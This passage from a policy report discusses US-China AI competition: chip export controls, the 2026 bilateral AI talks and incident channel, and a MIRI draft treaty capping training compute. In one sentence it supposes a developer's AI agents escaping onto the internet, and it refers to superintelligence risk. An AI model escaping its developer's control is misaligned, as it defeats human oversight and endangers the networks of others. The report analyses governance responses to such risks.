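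Feith cites an estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1–2% as many. Chinese executives say the shortage hurts their companies. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025 a Tencent cloud executive called the lack of chips the most severe problem. Both executives had a commercial reason to want the export controls lifted, but they also had reason not to reveal a weakness to customers and investors.

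Even so, Chinese models are only about seven months behind. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic says this is because Chinese companies smuggle chips, use American ones through foreign data centers and systematically distill American models. Lohn estimates that the smuggled chips are worth billions of dollars. At about $31,000 each, $3 billion would buy some 97,000 H100s, more than twice as many as the 10²⁶ run above requires. If Anthropic is right, the government could make the controls work much better by enforcing them. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, said that of the factors the US can control, access to chips and the tools to make them matters most to the gap.

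Critics reply that the controls hold China back less than intended and have drawbacks of their own. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the belief that whichever country first builds something like human-level AI wins everything, which makes any Chinese progress look intolerable. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how Chinese companies have made up for scarce chips with better engineering. For example, they rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model for each piece of text. Methods like these can weaken a compute limit anywhere, because developers can publish them for others to use.

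The controls may also make China less willing to negotiate. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A longer lead would make either move more tempting. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a companion to IFP's report, argues instead that a longer lead gives the United States more leverage in negotiations.

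Both effects are plausible, but the controls look more useful for a slowdown of a year or two than for a longer one. Chips will still be scarce in China next year, but Chinese factories will improve over time. Lifting the controls might not slow that improvement much, since, as Lohn notes, China itself has restricted purchases of American chips.

### What governments have agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree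 to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Amodei praised the incident channel in his November essay.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that US-China talks would cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, with the next round due at a summit in Shenzhen the following week. Neither measure limits the pace of development, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the talks involve no commitment to slow it. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

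EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that even for the incident channel, public statements a week after Bessent's speech still left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped onto the internet, a prompt warning could give American companies time to protect their networks, but it wouldn't show how fast that developer was building its next model.

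IFP recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. The Center for American Progress wanted the two countries to use their September meeting to start discussing how to gain time for AI control to catch up. Britain has proposed a compact among the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries. The compact would involve more of the governments that host data centers, but Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, isn't a G20 member.

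China's response to Amodei was hostile. Its commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reports. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang pointed out that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models.

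These objections to Amodei's terms leave open which terms China would accept. At the September summit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). China also has more experience regulating AI than the United States does. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese regulators have built a system of compulsory model registration and testing over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. If Beijing wanted a pace limit, it could probably impose one on its own companies sooner than Washington could.

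Xiang raised the hardest problem for a joint limit. China has little reason to accept a common growth rate that preserves the American lead. A common ceiling would let China catch up, but Amodei's argument for pacing depends on the United States staying ahead. The same problem divides leading companies from trailing ones.

### A treaty at the strict end of the range

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes the second course. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and sit on the agreement's governing council.

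The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The 10²⁴ limit is far below the current frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so its developer could not have trained it under the treaty. People could keep using existing models.

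To enforce the limit, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors continuing physical access. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 30% of capacity, 16 H100s would take 24 days to reach 10²² operations and more than six and a half years to reach 10²⁴. A small secret cluster could therefore complete a run large enough to require approval, but it would be nearly useless for one large enough to be forbidden.

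The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise undermine the compute limit. If methods improved threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations four years from now would match a run 81 times larger today, which is close to California's threshold. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since researchers can do some of the work with very few chips.

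Chinese participation would allow a much longer slowdown. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years, compared with about six months if the United States stopped alone. By the earlier formula, a coalition with a two-year lead could move at half speed for four years before losing it. This would delay progress by two years, as much as Amodei hoped for. To slow down for longer, the coalition would have to bring in nearly everyone else. It could offer security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that joined, and impose economic sanctions on those that refused.

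*The scramble* describes a more modest start, an interim US–China deal that governments would negotiate in two to four weeks. Its strict requirements on large data centers would give governments about three months to work out a better one. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff at developers and data centers could make a forbidden training run very hard to hide.

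Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would give up beneficial AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections could leak sensitive information. The treaty would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They also acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken the treaty and that the political will for it doesn't exist.

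Scher and colleagues accept the treaty's costs because they think AI developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, so for him a halt lasting decades would sacrifice medical progress for little benefit. Scher and colleagues also count the loss of the American lead in AI among the treaty's costs. Giving up that lead would make the treaty very hard to get through the Senate, but it may be the part most likely to interest the Chinese government.
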